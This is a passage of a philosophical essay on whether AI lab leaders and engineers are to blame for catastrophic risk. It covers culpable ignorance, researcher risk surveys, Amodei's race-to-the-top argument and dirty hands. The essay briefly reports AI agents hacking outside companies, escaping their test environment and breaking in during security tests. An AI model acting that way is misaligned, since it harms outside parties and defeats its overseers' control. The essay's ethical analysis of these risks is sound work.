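1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if they are to blame for an earlier failure that caused it, such as not reading a report.
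3. If they did not realise that the earlier failure was wrong, they were acting out of ignorance then too, and steps 1 and 2 apply again.
4. So blame has to begin with something the person did while knowing it was wrong.

Suppose an engineer skipped a report on a model's dangers because it looked alarmist. On this argument, the engineer is to blame for building the model only if, at some point, they thought "I really ought to read this" and still didn't. Rosen adds that such moments are hard to identify, because someone who seems to be defying their own judgement may instead have changed their mind. He concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame. He also extends the excuse to moral mistakes, so it would cover a developer who knew the odds and sincerely thought it was fine to risk other people's lives.

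Clifford's example of the shipowner is compatible with Rosen's argument. Clifford says the man "knowingly and willingly" talked himself into his belief, which looks like the knowing wrong that Rosen requires for blame. An owner who never felt a doubt, because he never concerned himself with other people's safety, is a harder case. Rosen's argument seems to excuse him, although he cared less about his passengers than Clifford's owner, who had to struggle with his conscience.

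William FitzPatrick's reply, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), deals with this second owner. People can be ignorant because they are arrogant, lazy, dismissive or incurious, and FitzPatrick thinks we can blame them for indulging those vices even if they never thought they were doing wrong. For him, blame depends on whether we could reasonably have expected them to do better, given their abilities and opportunities. He was writing mainly about ignorance of right and wrong, but his reply applies at least as well to ignorance of facts.

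A defender of Rosen can ask how the second owner was supposed to notice his own arrogance. This is a fair question about someone who grew up among equally careless people, but it has much less force for a researcher at a frontier lab, who has scientific training, access to test results, and colleagues who discuss the danger. By September 2026 even the general public had heard about it, after an online panic over researchers' risk estimates of 10% or 20% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Researchers at a lab who still haven't looked into the matter have had every opportunity to do so.

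### What a doubter has to weigh

The best-known evidence of what AI researchers think comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016. Its 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or something similar. For the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 paper that put the same question to 241 AI models, still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers.

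In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 of the researchers it surveyed how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures. Other respondents answered slightly different versions of the question, one of which had a median answer of 10%.

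Frightened researchers may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can matter a great deal. At the public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer beforehand was about 50%. But AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, and 95% of the people who began the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This suggests that committed worriers did not produce the result. It also means that many of the answers were first impressions, which are weak evidence of how large the risk is.

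Other objections concern the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers state their concerns in their own words, and only 3% were most worried about existential risk. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of those invited to that survey replied. The two results are also compatible, since a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

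More recent surveys used different questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

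An engineer does not have to adopt the median estimate, but one who puts the risk at practically zero disagrees with a large part of the profession and needs a reason to think those colleagues are wrong.

### A sceptic with reasons

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have such a reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. They argue that the usual story of catastrophe leaves out this stage, since a company or government gives a system control over something important only after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. An AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to endanger everyone would therefore fail, and lose its users' trust, long before it had the power to do so. They don't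 conclude that AI is harmless, and they want governments to build up society's resilience, its ability to absorb and recover from harm, which would be useful whether or not they are right about the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor identify the step they reject in the opposing argument, and events can count against their view, so they are not reasoning like the shipowner. Some events already did in 2026, when OpenAI agents that nobody had decided to trust hacked outside companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people discovered the attack and the damage was limited, but the incident suggests that an AI system can gain access to important things without first earning anyone's trust. Clifford insisted that an inquiry is never settled once and for all, so an engineer who found their argument convincing in 2025 should have reexamined it since.

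*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) makes a different sceptical argument, that the industry's extinction odds have no data behind them and distract from what is really going on. AI Impacts accepts that such figures are rough guesses, but replies that rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on guesses about the future. Even if Shendruk is right, the argument doesn't show that the danger is small, because if nobody can calculate the risk, a developer has no calculation to support calling it negligible.

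People can also study the arguments at length and still disagree. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts worked together to find out why their views differed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. At least one group must have been badly wrong, but neither had refused to look at the evidence.

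### A 1% chance is not disbelief

Many developers who call themselves sceptics think a catastrophe is unlikely, which is different from thinking that it won't happen. A developer who puts the chance that advanced AI kills everyone at 1% cannot claim to believe it is safe, just as a shipowner who thought that one voyage in a hundred would drown all the passengers could not claim to believe his ship was safe. Clifford held that people must often act on probabilities before they have enough evidence to justify belief.

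What the developer should do about a 1% risk depends on the rule for acting under risk. One rule is to save as many lives as possible on average. A 1% chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Suppose, as before, that a year's delay leads to 10 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Under this rule, the delay is worth it if it prevents more than 10 million expected deaths, an eighth of the 80 million, so it must lower the risk from 1% to below 0.875%. The table compares this rule with three others, for the developer and for someone who puts the risk at 0.001%.

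| Rule | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives on average | Delay for a year if that removes more than an eighth of the risk | Don't delay |
| Keep the risk below a fixed limit of 2% | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Avoid the worst possible outcome | Stop | Stop |
| Get consent for any serious risk | Ask first | Perhaps no need to ask |

The person in the first row sees a 0.001% risk, which means only 80,000 expected deaths, so a year's delay would cause far more deaths than it could prevent. The second rule depends entirely on where the limit is. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many frameworks treat a 10% risk over five years as intolerable and that such a risk would normally trigger compulsory precautions, but 1% is well below that. A limit also protects people only if someone stops when the risk reaches it. In IST's *Safety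 Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of people working in US national security, 61% thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was already at or above their own limit for pushing ahead to keep America's lead.

The third rule does not depend on probability, so it would forbid AI to both people, along with almost any other technology that might conceivably end in disaster. Häggström's taxi driver would have broken the last rule by jumping the gap, where the risk was also 1%.

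No single developer is responsible for all 80 million expected deaths. But a developer responsible for a ten-thousandth of the risk would still be adding 8,000 expected deaths by their own estimate. That developer cannot claim disbelief as an excuse, and so needs a justification for taking the risk.

### The sceptic and the worried builder

Suppose two engineers do the same work at the same lab. After an honest inquiry, one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.001%, while the other puts it at 20%. The sceptic's belief seems to be at least a partial excuse, which the worried engineer lacks. Some prominent researchers at the labs resemble the worried engineer. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

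People who take the danger seriously may be more to blame than those who dismiss it. If two drivers have faulty brakes and only one knows, the one who knows is more to blame for setting out. Being frank about the brakes does not reduce that blame, though it is still valuable because it lets other people get out of the way. The worried engineer may also have a justification, such as keeping a more careless person out of the job, but it has to be a good one.

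If every sincere belief excused developers, they would be rewarded for not finding out about the danger. A driver who ignores a grinding noise for weeks cannot plead ignorance of the brake problem, and FitzPatrick would say the same of a developer who dismisses every warning unread. Sceptics are less to blame only if they have inquired honestly into the danger.

People who defend worried builders often say that these builders take more care. Lepora and Goodin's formula for complicity can illustrate how much more care would bring their blame down to a sceptic's. With the badness of the wrong again set at 100 and no shared purpose, suppose the sceptic's responsibility is 0.3, the worried engineer's is 0.9, and each contributes 0.01. The sceptic's blame is then 0.3 × 100 × 0.01, or 0.3, and the engineer's is 0.9. The engineer would have to cut their contribution by two-thirds to match the sceptic.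 If the sceptic had avoided the evidence and so deserved a responsibility of 0.8, a cut of one-ninth would be enough. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that a little extra care may not make up for knowing much more.

It is hard to establish whether worried builders take more care. Anthropic, whose leaders have long talked about the danger, voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel treated this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5 by mid-June 2026, and it later disclosed break-ins by its models during security tests. One company's record cannot show what its staff would have done if they had been less worried.

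Worried builders may also do more harm than sceptics in some cases. A researcher who thinks AI will soon be immensely powerful has a reason to fear it and a reason to build it first, while a sceptic who expects an ordinary product may see less need to rush. Worry doesn't always affect what people do, either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an academic researcher's account from November 2026, describes colleagues who expect AI to surpass humans at every mental task soon but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". The tests an engineer insisted on and the tasks they refused are better evidence of whether their worry makes a difference than the odds they give of disaster.

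### Telling honest from convenient disbelief

Nobody can see directly why someone holds a belief, but some behaviour is evidence of the reason. Clifford's test is whether the person avoids books and people that might raise doubts. An engineer who has read the strongest case for danger, and can explain it in terms its defenders would accept, at least passes that test.

Another sign of sincerity is whether someone judges good and bad forecasts by the same standard. A developer may dismiss forecasts of catastrophe as speculation while accepting equally speculative forecasts that AI will cure cancer or earn the lab trillions of dollars. A general distrust of forecasts is more respectable. Many academics learned it from the "AI winters", when earlier researchers had lost credibility by promising too much. But *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* points out that AI already has so many abilities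 that people no longer need to speculate much. If a sceptic said in 2023 that AI was harmless because it could not do research mathematics, and in 2026 gives a new reason for the same conclusion, the first reason probably wasn't what convinced them.

The timing of a change of mind can also be revealing. Someone who worried about AI for years and stopped a month after joining a lab may have learned something reassuring there, but should be able to say what it was. Colleagues could also ask whether people with nothing to gain also doubt the danger. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was at least 5% among both university and industry researchers, so working in industry does not by itself seem to make people dismiss the danger.

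Finally, a sincere sceptic should have little objection to some precautions. If a lab's leaders really think the chance of a disaster is one in 100,000, they should expect an independent safety test to find nothing alarming, and a promise to pay for any disaster to cost them very little. They may have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding groundless lawsuits. But if they refuse even a confidential test that would take a week, that is a reason to doubt their sincerity.

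## The argument that a careful lab should compete

Developers who worry about AI usually justify building it with the lesser-evil argument that a careful developer should compete because a worse one would otherwise lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a detailed version in two essays in the autumn of 2026.

### Amodei's case

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, rejects both refusing to build AI and building it as fast as possible. He thinks that refusing would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic instead aims to show that a company can build carefully and still make money, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. He calls this a "race to the top".

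Amodei (2026) explains this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The chance that AI causes a disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, what safeguards they add against misuse, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Since many companies and countries can build powerful AI, how each of them builds it matters a great deal. Amodei also expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones.

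A careful lab can change how its rivals build, because they can copy its published safety methods and have to compete with it for staff. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concludes that a company run this way can make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. But he admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading lab has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

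OpenAI and Google DeepMind defend their work on grounds that, unlike Amodei's argument, don't depend on a rival being worse. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That is a case for having several labs, whether or not OpenAI is the best of them. Altman also claims to be careful, saying in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. Google DeepMind says it has a council to guard against extreme risks from AGI, in a statement quoted in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025).

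### When competing lowers the risk

Whether the argument works depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the careful lab leads if it competes, *r*₁ the risk of catastrophe if it leads, *r*₂ the risk if a rival leads, and *a* the risk added by the extra competition. If the careful lab stays out, a rival leads and the risk is *r*₂. If it competes, the risk is

*q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂ + *a*

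Competing therefore lowers the risk only if

*q*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) > *a*

Suppose the lab has a 30% chance of leading, and the risk is 15% if it leads and 20% if a rival does. The left-hand side is then 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. If the extra competition adds more risk than that, perhaps because rivals skip tests to keep up, the careful lab has made the world more dangerous, even though the risk would be a quarter lower with it in the lead than with a rival.

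Racing may also make the careful lab less careful. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said, "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). If cutting corners raised the lab's own risk from 15% to 18%, the lab could add only 0.6 percentage points of risk through extra competition before doing more harm than good.

Amodei can fairly object that the inequality leaves out the race to the top. Let *s* be the amount by which the lab's example lowers the risk when a rival leads. The condition becomes

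*q*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + (1 − *q*)*s* > *a*

If *s* is 2 points, the left-hand side in the original example rises from 1.5 points to 2.9. A lab that will probably never lead can now justify competing if its rivals learn enough from it.

But this also weakens the case for trying to lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic's strategy induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that a lab can run the race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees that it works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. With invented figures, and the same risks of 15% and 20% as before, staying slightly behind can be much the better choice:

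| Strategy | Chance of leading | Risk removed from rivals (*s*) | Risk added by competition (*a*) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the lead | 30% | 2 points | 3 points | Up 0.1 points |
| Stay slightly behind | 10% | 1.5 points | 1 point | Down 0.85 points |

A lab that races for the lead should compare the likely results of racing with those of its other options, such as following at a distance or only doing safety research, and not just with what would happen if the lab didn't exist.

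The effect of a careful lab's entry also depends on which rival it displaces. Suppose that without it, two labs would each have an even chance of leading, one with a risk of 15% and the other with a risk of 25%, for an average of 20%. A newcomer with a risk of 15% and a 30% chance of leading would lower that average only if it took some of its chance from the reckless lab. If it hired the researchers and won the customers who would have gone to the other careful lab, it might take the whole 30% from that lab. The reckless lab would then still lead half the time, and the total risk would still be 20% before adding anything for the extra competition.

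### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

A lab that enters the race to keep out a worse developer may look like the worse developer to everyone else. Suppose four labs are equally dangerous. One is already building powerful AI, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the other three consider joining it one after another. Each newcomer thinks the risk would be 15% if it led and 20% if any other lab did. Each also expects the same chance of leading as every other lab in the race, and knows that its entry will add 1 percentage point to the risk.

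| Newcomer | Chance of leading | Change it expects from entering | Actual change | Actual total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | Down 1.5 points | Up 1 point | 21% |
| Second | 1/3 | Down 0.7 points | Up 1 point | 22% |
| Third | 1/4 | Down 0.25 points | Up 1 point | 23% |

A fourth newcomer would expect its entry to leave the risk unchanged, and might stay out. The three that entered calculate that together they have brought the risk below 18%, but they have raised it to 23%. Their arithmetic is correct, but each started from a flattering belief about itself, and labs with such beliefs are the most likely to enter.

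Even a lab that is right about its own risk can raise the total risk by entering. Other labs may copy its lesser-evil argument and enter too, which helps create the race the lab fears. Suppose the first newcomer's risk really is 15%. If it were the only one to enter, the total would fall to 18.5%. If the other two follow, the total is 21.75%, which is worse than if nobody had entered. A lab that could have expected others to copy its argument should count the danger they add as part of *a*.

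### George and the problem of worse actors

George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, faces a simpler version of the choice. If he refuses a weapons job, a more zealous person will take it. He has just finished his doctorate, is in bad health, and has a family to support and few other prospects. Williams thought that simply telling George to choose the better outcome ignores his integrity, because George's convictions are part of who he is and he cannot treat them as one more consideration to be outweighed by what somebody else will do.

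One reply is that integrity means being faithful to all of one's commitments, including those to one's family and to the people the weapons might kill. On this view, George could take the job and keep his integrity if he took it reluctantly, made slow progress and supported a ban on the weapons. If he accepted promotions and bonuses and then moved to an even worse manufacturer, his friends would be right to doubt that he had ever been reluctant.

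A careful lab differs from George in two ways. George does good by being slower than the zealot, whereas a lab that wants to lead has to work as fast as its rivals. George also keeps the zealot out by filling the only post, so in the inequality his *q* is 1 and his *a* is 0. Anthropic doesn't stop OpenAI from building a model by building one itself.

Philosophers call George's predicament the moral problem of worse actors. It arises when someone has strong moral reasons not to do something, but if they refuse, someone else will do it with much worse results. Companies face it too. The Canadian company Talisman owned part of an oil venture in Sudan that was helping to pay for the government's war. It sold its stake under pressure from campaigners, but the buyer, an Indian oil company, was less open to such pressure, and the Canadian government lost influence over the Sudanese government.

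It is hard to say how much worse the other actor must be to justify taking part. An officer ordered to massacre 1,000 villagers can't justify leading the attack by saying that the second-in-command would kill the same 1,000 and also break someone's finger. But if George's refusal would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, it would be absurd to tell him to ignore them. Between these extremes, the justification weakens as the difference between the two actors shrinks and as it becomes less certain that the worse one would act. A lab that expects to lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.9% therefore has a weak case, though that reduction would still prevent 8 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

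Some critics reject this kind of weighing when the act is building something that could kill everyone. If several people are planning to murder Bob, they argue, nobody else may join in with a plan that is slightly less likely to succeed. Defenders of careful labs instead compare them to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. But surgeons need consent, which the labs lack. Nuclear weapons may be a better comparison. A country that keeps them exposes everyone to the risk of an accidental war, yet many supporters of disarmament don't think that one country should disarm alone. Its weapons may at least deter an attack. For the careful lab to have a similar defence, its models would have to protect people from its rivals' models, as Amodei hopes they will.

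A lab that is more careful than its rivals about protecting people might be no more careful about how it treats AI systems. Bradley and Saad argue that future AI systems might have interests of their own, and that some methods of aligning them, such as confining them or modifying their goals, could then wrong them.

Anyone who relies on the lesser-evil argument should also try to make it unnecessary. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be right to build superintelligence because one would do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances. If George took the job and then lobbied against a ban on chemical weapons, he would undermine his own defence.

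### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training AI to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He resigned about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, in November 2026. In it, he explains that he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed" (Zarkesh, 2026).

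Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founding premise was sincere, that its staff are unusually altruistic, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that the premise makes compromises on safety easier to justify, because people who think their company will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. He recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually thought it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. Along the way it dropped a commitment to pause capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions. He was disturbed by how hard it seemed to make any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind.

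Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic has an incentive to stay pessimistic about other labs' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI, because it justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of them. In the inequality, a high *r*₂ makes racing look right, so people who want to keep racing have a motive to overestimate it. Individuals also have a motive to believe that their work is justified, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that it may be harmful. Zarkesh says he did not see the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

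He gives Anthropic a lot of credit. It has published valuable safety research, set precedents for transparency, worked with politicians on regulation and made the public more aware of the danger. More recently it let in outside evaluators, delayed its next major training run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety. But he finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect. He thinks it has significantly sped up the race (a charge that needs its own examination) and that its hawkish views of its competitors and China have hampered cooperation.

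As an example of a missed chance for trust, Zarkesh cites OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs usually guard these figures closely, and OpenAI published them without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, though he concedes that the losses are only a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may favour limits based on them because such limits would suit it. He fears that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to almost any shared limit, and might not be able to tell those objections apart from its own interests. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, adds that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to speak directly, and that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

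A lab with an incentive to think badly of a rival may still be right about it. In 2026, Anthropic had reasons to distrust OpenAI's precautions, including the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment. Zarkesh is only one former employee, and people who resign have a motive to believe they were right to leave. His argument is better read as a reason for someone other than Anthropic to estimate how dangerous its rivals are, and it also applies to OpenAI, which has the same incentive to think badly of Anthropic.

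### What Amodei says in reply, and what would settle it

Amodei had answered a similar charge in October, in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, had listed nine things that seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's stated concerns. These included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the dropped commitment to pause, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the deals and the spending were ordinary business, and that changing the pause commitment gave Anthropic the flexibility it needed. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the comment about second place.

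Amodei then gave his own list of choices that had helped safety but lost Anthropic money or political favour. The company supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was very unpopular. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thinks these choices far outweigh Calvin's list.

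Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported at the end of November that Anthropic was delaying the training of a new model. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

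Costly choices are good evidence of sincerity, although Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic into some of them. Such choices also suggest that *r*₁ is lower than it would otherwise be. They are much weaker evidence about *a*. A company can give up a lot of revenue and still push its rivals to hurry, so even a perfectly sincere lab can fail to satisfy the inequality.

It would be better to have separate evidence for each quantity. To compare *r*₁ with *r*₂, the same outside evaluators could run the same tests at several labs and count accidents and near misses the same way. Amodei says that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic. If the evaluators found little difference between the labs, Anthropic could justify competing only by its effect on the other labs.

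There is some evidence of such an effect. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that when Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same. This evidence would be stronger if OpenAI's records showed that it had not already been planning to do so. Evidence that rivals also copied good practices from labs that were behind would weaken the case for trying to lead. The added risk *a* is the hardest to measure, but rivals' internal schedules could show whether they cut tests or moved up a launch because of something Anthropic did.

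Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. That is the wrong test for the lesser-evil argument, because Anthropic could be making a disaster more likely by racing even if safe AI is possible. A lab that relies on the argument should also say in advance what evidence about its rivals, or about its effect on them, would make it give up the lead.

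## Dirty hands: what is still owed after a justified choice

Suppose that a lab lowers the risk of catastrophe by competing, and that its leader competes for that reason. The leader is still exposing eight billion people to a serious danger without asking them. On one view, the good reason leaves the leader with nothing to answer for. On another, a person can make the best available choice and still do wrong in making it, a predicament philosophers call "dirty hands".

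### The politician and the hidden bombs

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, took the term "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In his main example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, set to explode within 24 hours, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and often said so in his campaign. He orders the rebel leader tortured anyway, to save the people in the buildings.

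Walzer thinks giving the order is both the right decision and a moral crime. Sadness is not enough, because St Augustine's soldier also grieves over killing in a just war but believes he does no wrong, whereas the politician has done something he himself finds abominable. Walzer wants him to admit his guilt and bear it, because someone who was only a moral person would have refused to give the order, and someone who was only a politician would pretend his hands were clean.

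*Dirty Hands Defended* (Eggert, 2023) makes it seem less contradictory to call one act both right and wrong by separating what a person may do from what they owe to the people they harm. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Even if saving the five justifies this, it has no bearing on the one person's right not to be killed. That person never gave up the right, so the bystander wrongs them. The justification settles whether the bystander should have diverted the trolley, but not what they owe the victim's family.

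In 1973, Walzer thought that a good candidate might have to make a corrupt deal over school-building contracts to win an important election. By 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he accepted dirty hands only when the survival of a whole community was at stake. A lab leader who fears that a reckless rival will cause human extinction could appeal even to this stricter version, but one who fears losing customers could not.

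### Whether anything remains after the right choice

Bernard Williams, who invented the case of George the chemist, gave the best-known account of what remains after a justified wrong. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), he compares conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who works out which of two conflicting beliefs is true gives up the other, but someone who chooses between two incompatible things they want may go on wanting the one they didn't choose. Williams thinks duties are more like desires, so a duty that a person rightly sets aside can survive as regret. Philosophers call what survives a moral remainder. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggested that it may include a duty to make reparations.

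The philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker makes this easier to accept. Caught in a blizzard, the hiker breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that the hiker was right to do so but should still pay for the furniture.

Kai Nielsen (2007), in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, denies that the politician is guilty. He thinks that someone who faces two evils does the right thing by choosing the lesser, and that a decent person may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, argued that the feeling is useful, since people who feel bad about breaking moral rules will not break them lightly.

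Walzer replies that guilt of this kind is useful only to people who don't accept Hare's explanation of it. A politician who is convinced he did nothing wrong has no reason to keep feeling guilty. Walzer also imagines a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the soldiers rightly think the execution is just, it is good that the trick spares them distress. But if a soldier believes the victim is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, Walzer doubts that the belief was serious. A lab leader who thinks the public never agreed to the danger, and who takes comfort in the thought that a rival's model may be the one that causes the disaster, is like that soldier.

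Nielsen is right that feelings prove little, and Eggert agrees that they can be mistaken. The hiker's debt is better evidence of a remainder because it does not depend on how the hiker feels. A consequentialist can also explain the debt, because if hikers never had to pay, they would break into cabins even in light rain. But a consequentialist would send the money wherever it did the most good, while on Eggert's view the hiker may owe it to the cabin's owner. A lab that spends heavily on safety research could therefore satisfy the consequentialist and still owe something to the people it endangers.

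### How a founder differs from Walzer's politician

Walzer's politician acts in the name of voters who can remove him. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making such decisions (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, despite what they say about respecting democracy.

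Winning an election does not entitle anyone to do whatever the job seems to require, just as hiring a debt collector does not authorise the torture of debtors. A bystander does not need to be elected before diverting a trolley, but the bystander has no time to ask anyone. A private citizen who seized and tortured the rebel leader while the elected politician was in the next room could not have pleaded necessity, because someone with the authority to decide was available.

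Governments have had years to make decisions about AI, so the lesser-evil defence fails for lack of a mandate whenever a lab keeps for itself a decision that a public authority is ready to make, for example by lobbying to stop a regulator from gaining the power to block a release. Where governments have not acted, a lab leader may still be justified in going ahead for now, but owes more for doing so. The philosopher Martin Hollis wrote of elected leaders, "When their hands get dirty, so do ours." It is disputed whether that is fair to citizens who voted against them, but a lab leader has no voters to share the guilt with. Even an elected government could consent only for its own citizens, and the danger extends to everyone else.

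Founders also profit. Eggert limits dirty hands to acts that people do out of duty rather than for personal gain. Walzer is less strict, since he accepts that politicians who serve the public also gain power and glory for themselves. Profit defeats the defence only if it is the real motive, as it was for Gardner's arms dealer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Going public is weak evidence of motive, since a lab that competed only to keep a worse one from leading would also need capital. The founders' personal fortunes are harder to defend. The hiker may burn the chairs to stay alive but may not take the silver. Similarly, a lab may need billions for computers, but it does not need to make its founders rich. Founders who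 keep that money owe more, even if competing was right.

Walzer's politician was not responsible for the war, and Eggert describes people who face a terrible choice through no fault of their own. Some founders, by contrast, may have helped start the race that they now say forces them to compete. That would also increase what they owe, but it would not by itself make competing unjustified. Someone who carelessly sets a neighbour's house on fire should still break down the door to get the children out, and then owes the neighbour for both the fire damage and the door.

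The Stanford Encyclopedia agrees with Soares that people who plead necessity must try to change the circumstances. Its example is a politician who must briefly continue an unjust war, perhaps one they started, to withdraw without abandoning innocent people. If the politician makes no effort to change what led to the war, the plea "should ring hollow". By that standard, a lab leader who works to keep the race going cannot plead necessity.

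Some people in the industry may say that their hands are only "spattered", a term the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein uses for aid agencies whose food and medicine armed groups exploit. The agencies do not intend the harm, and other people inflict it. A lab could say something similar if a terrorist misused its model, although it has more control over the model than an agency has over stolen food. It could not say so if the model escaped its control, because the lab built the thing doing the damage.

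### Who decides what the guilty owe

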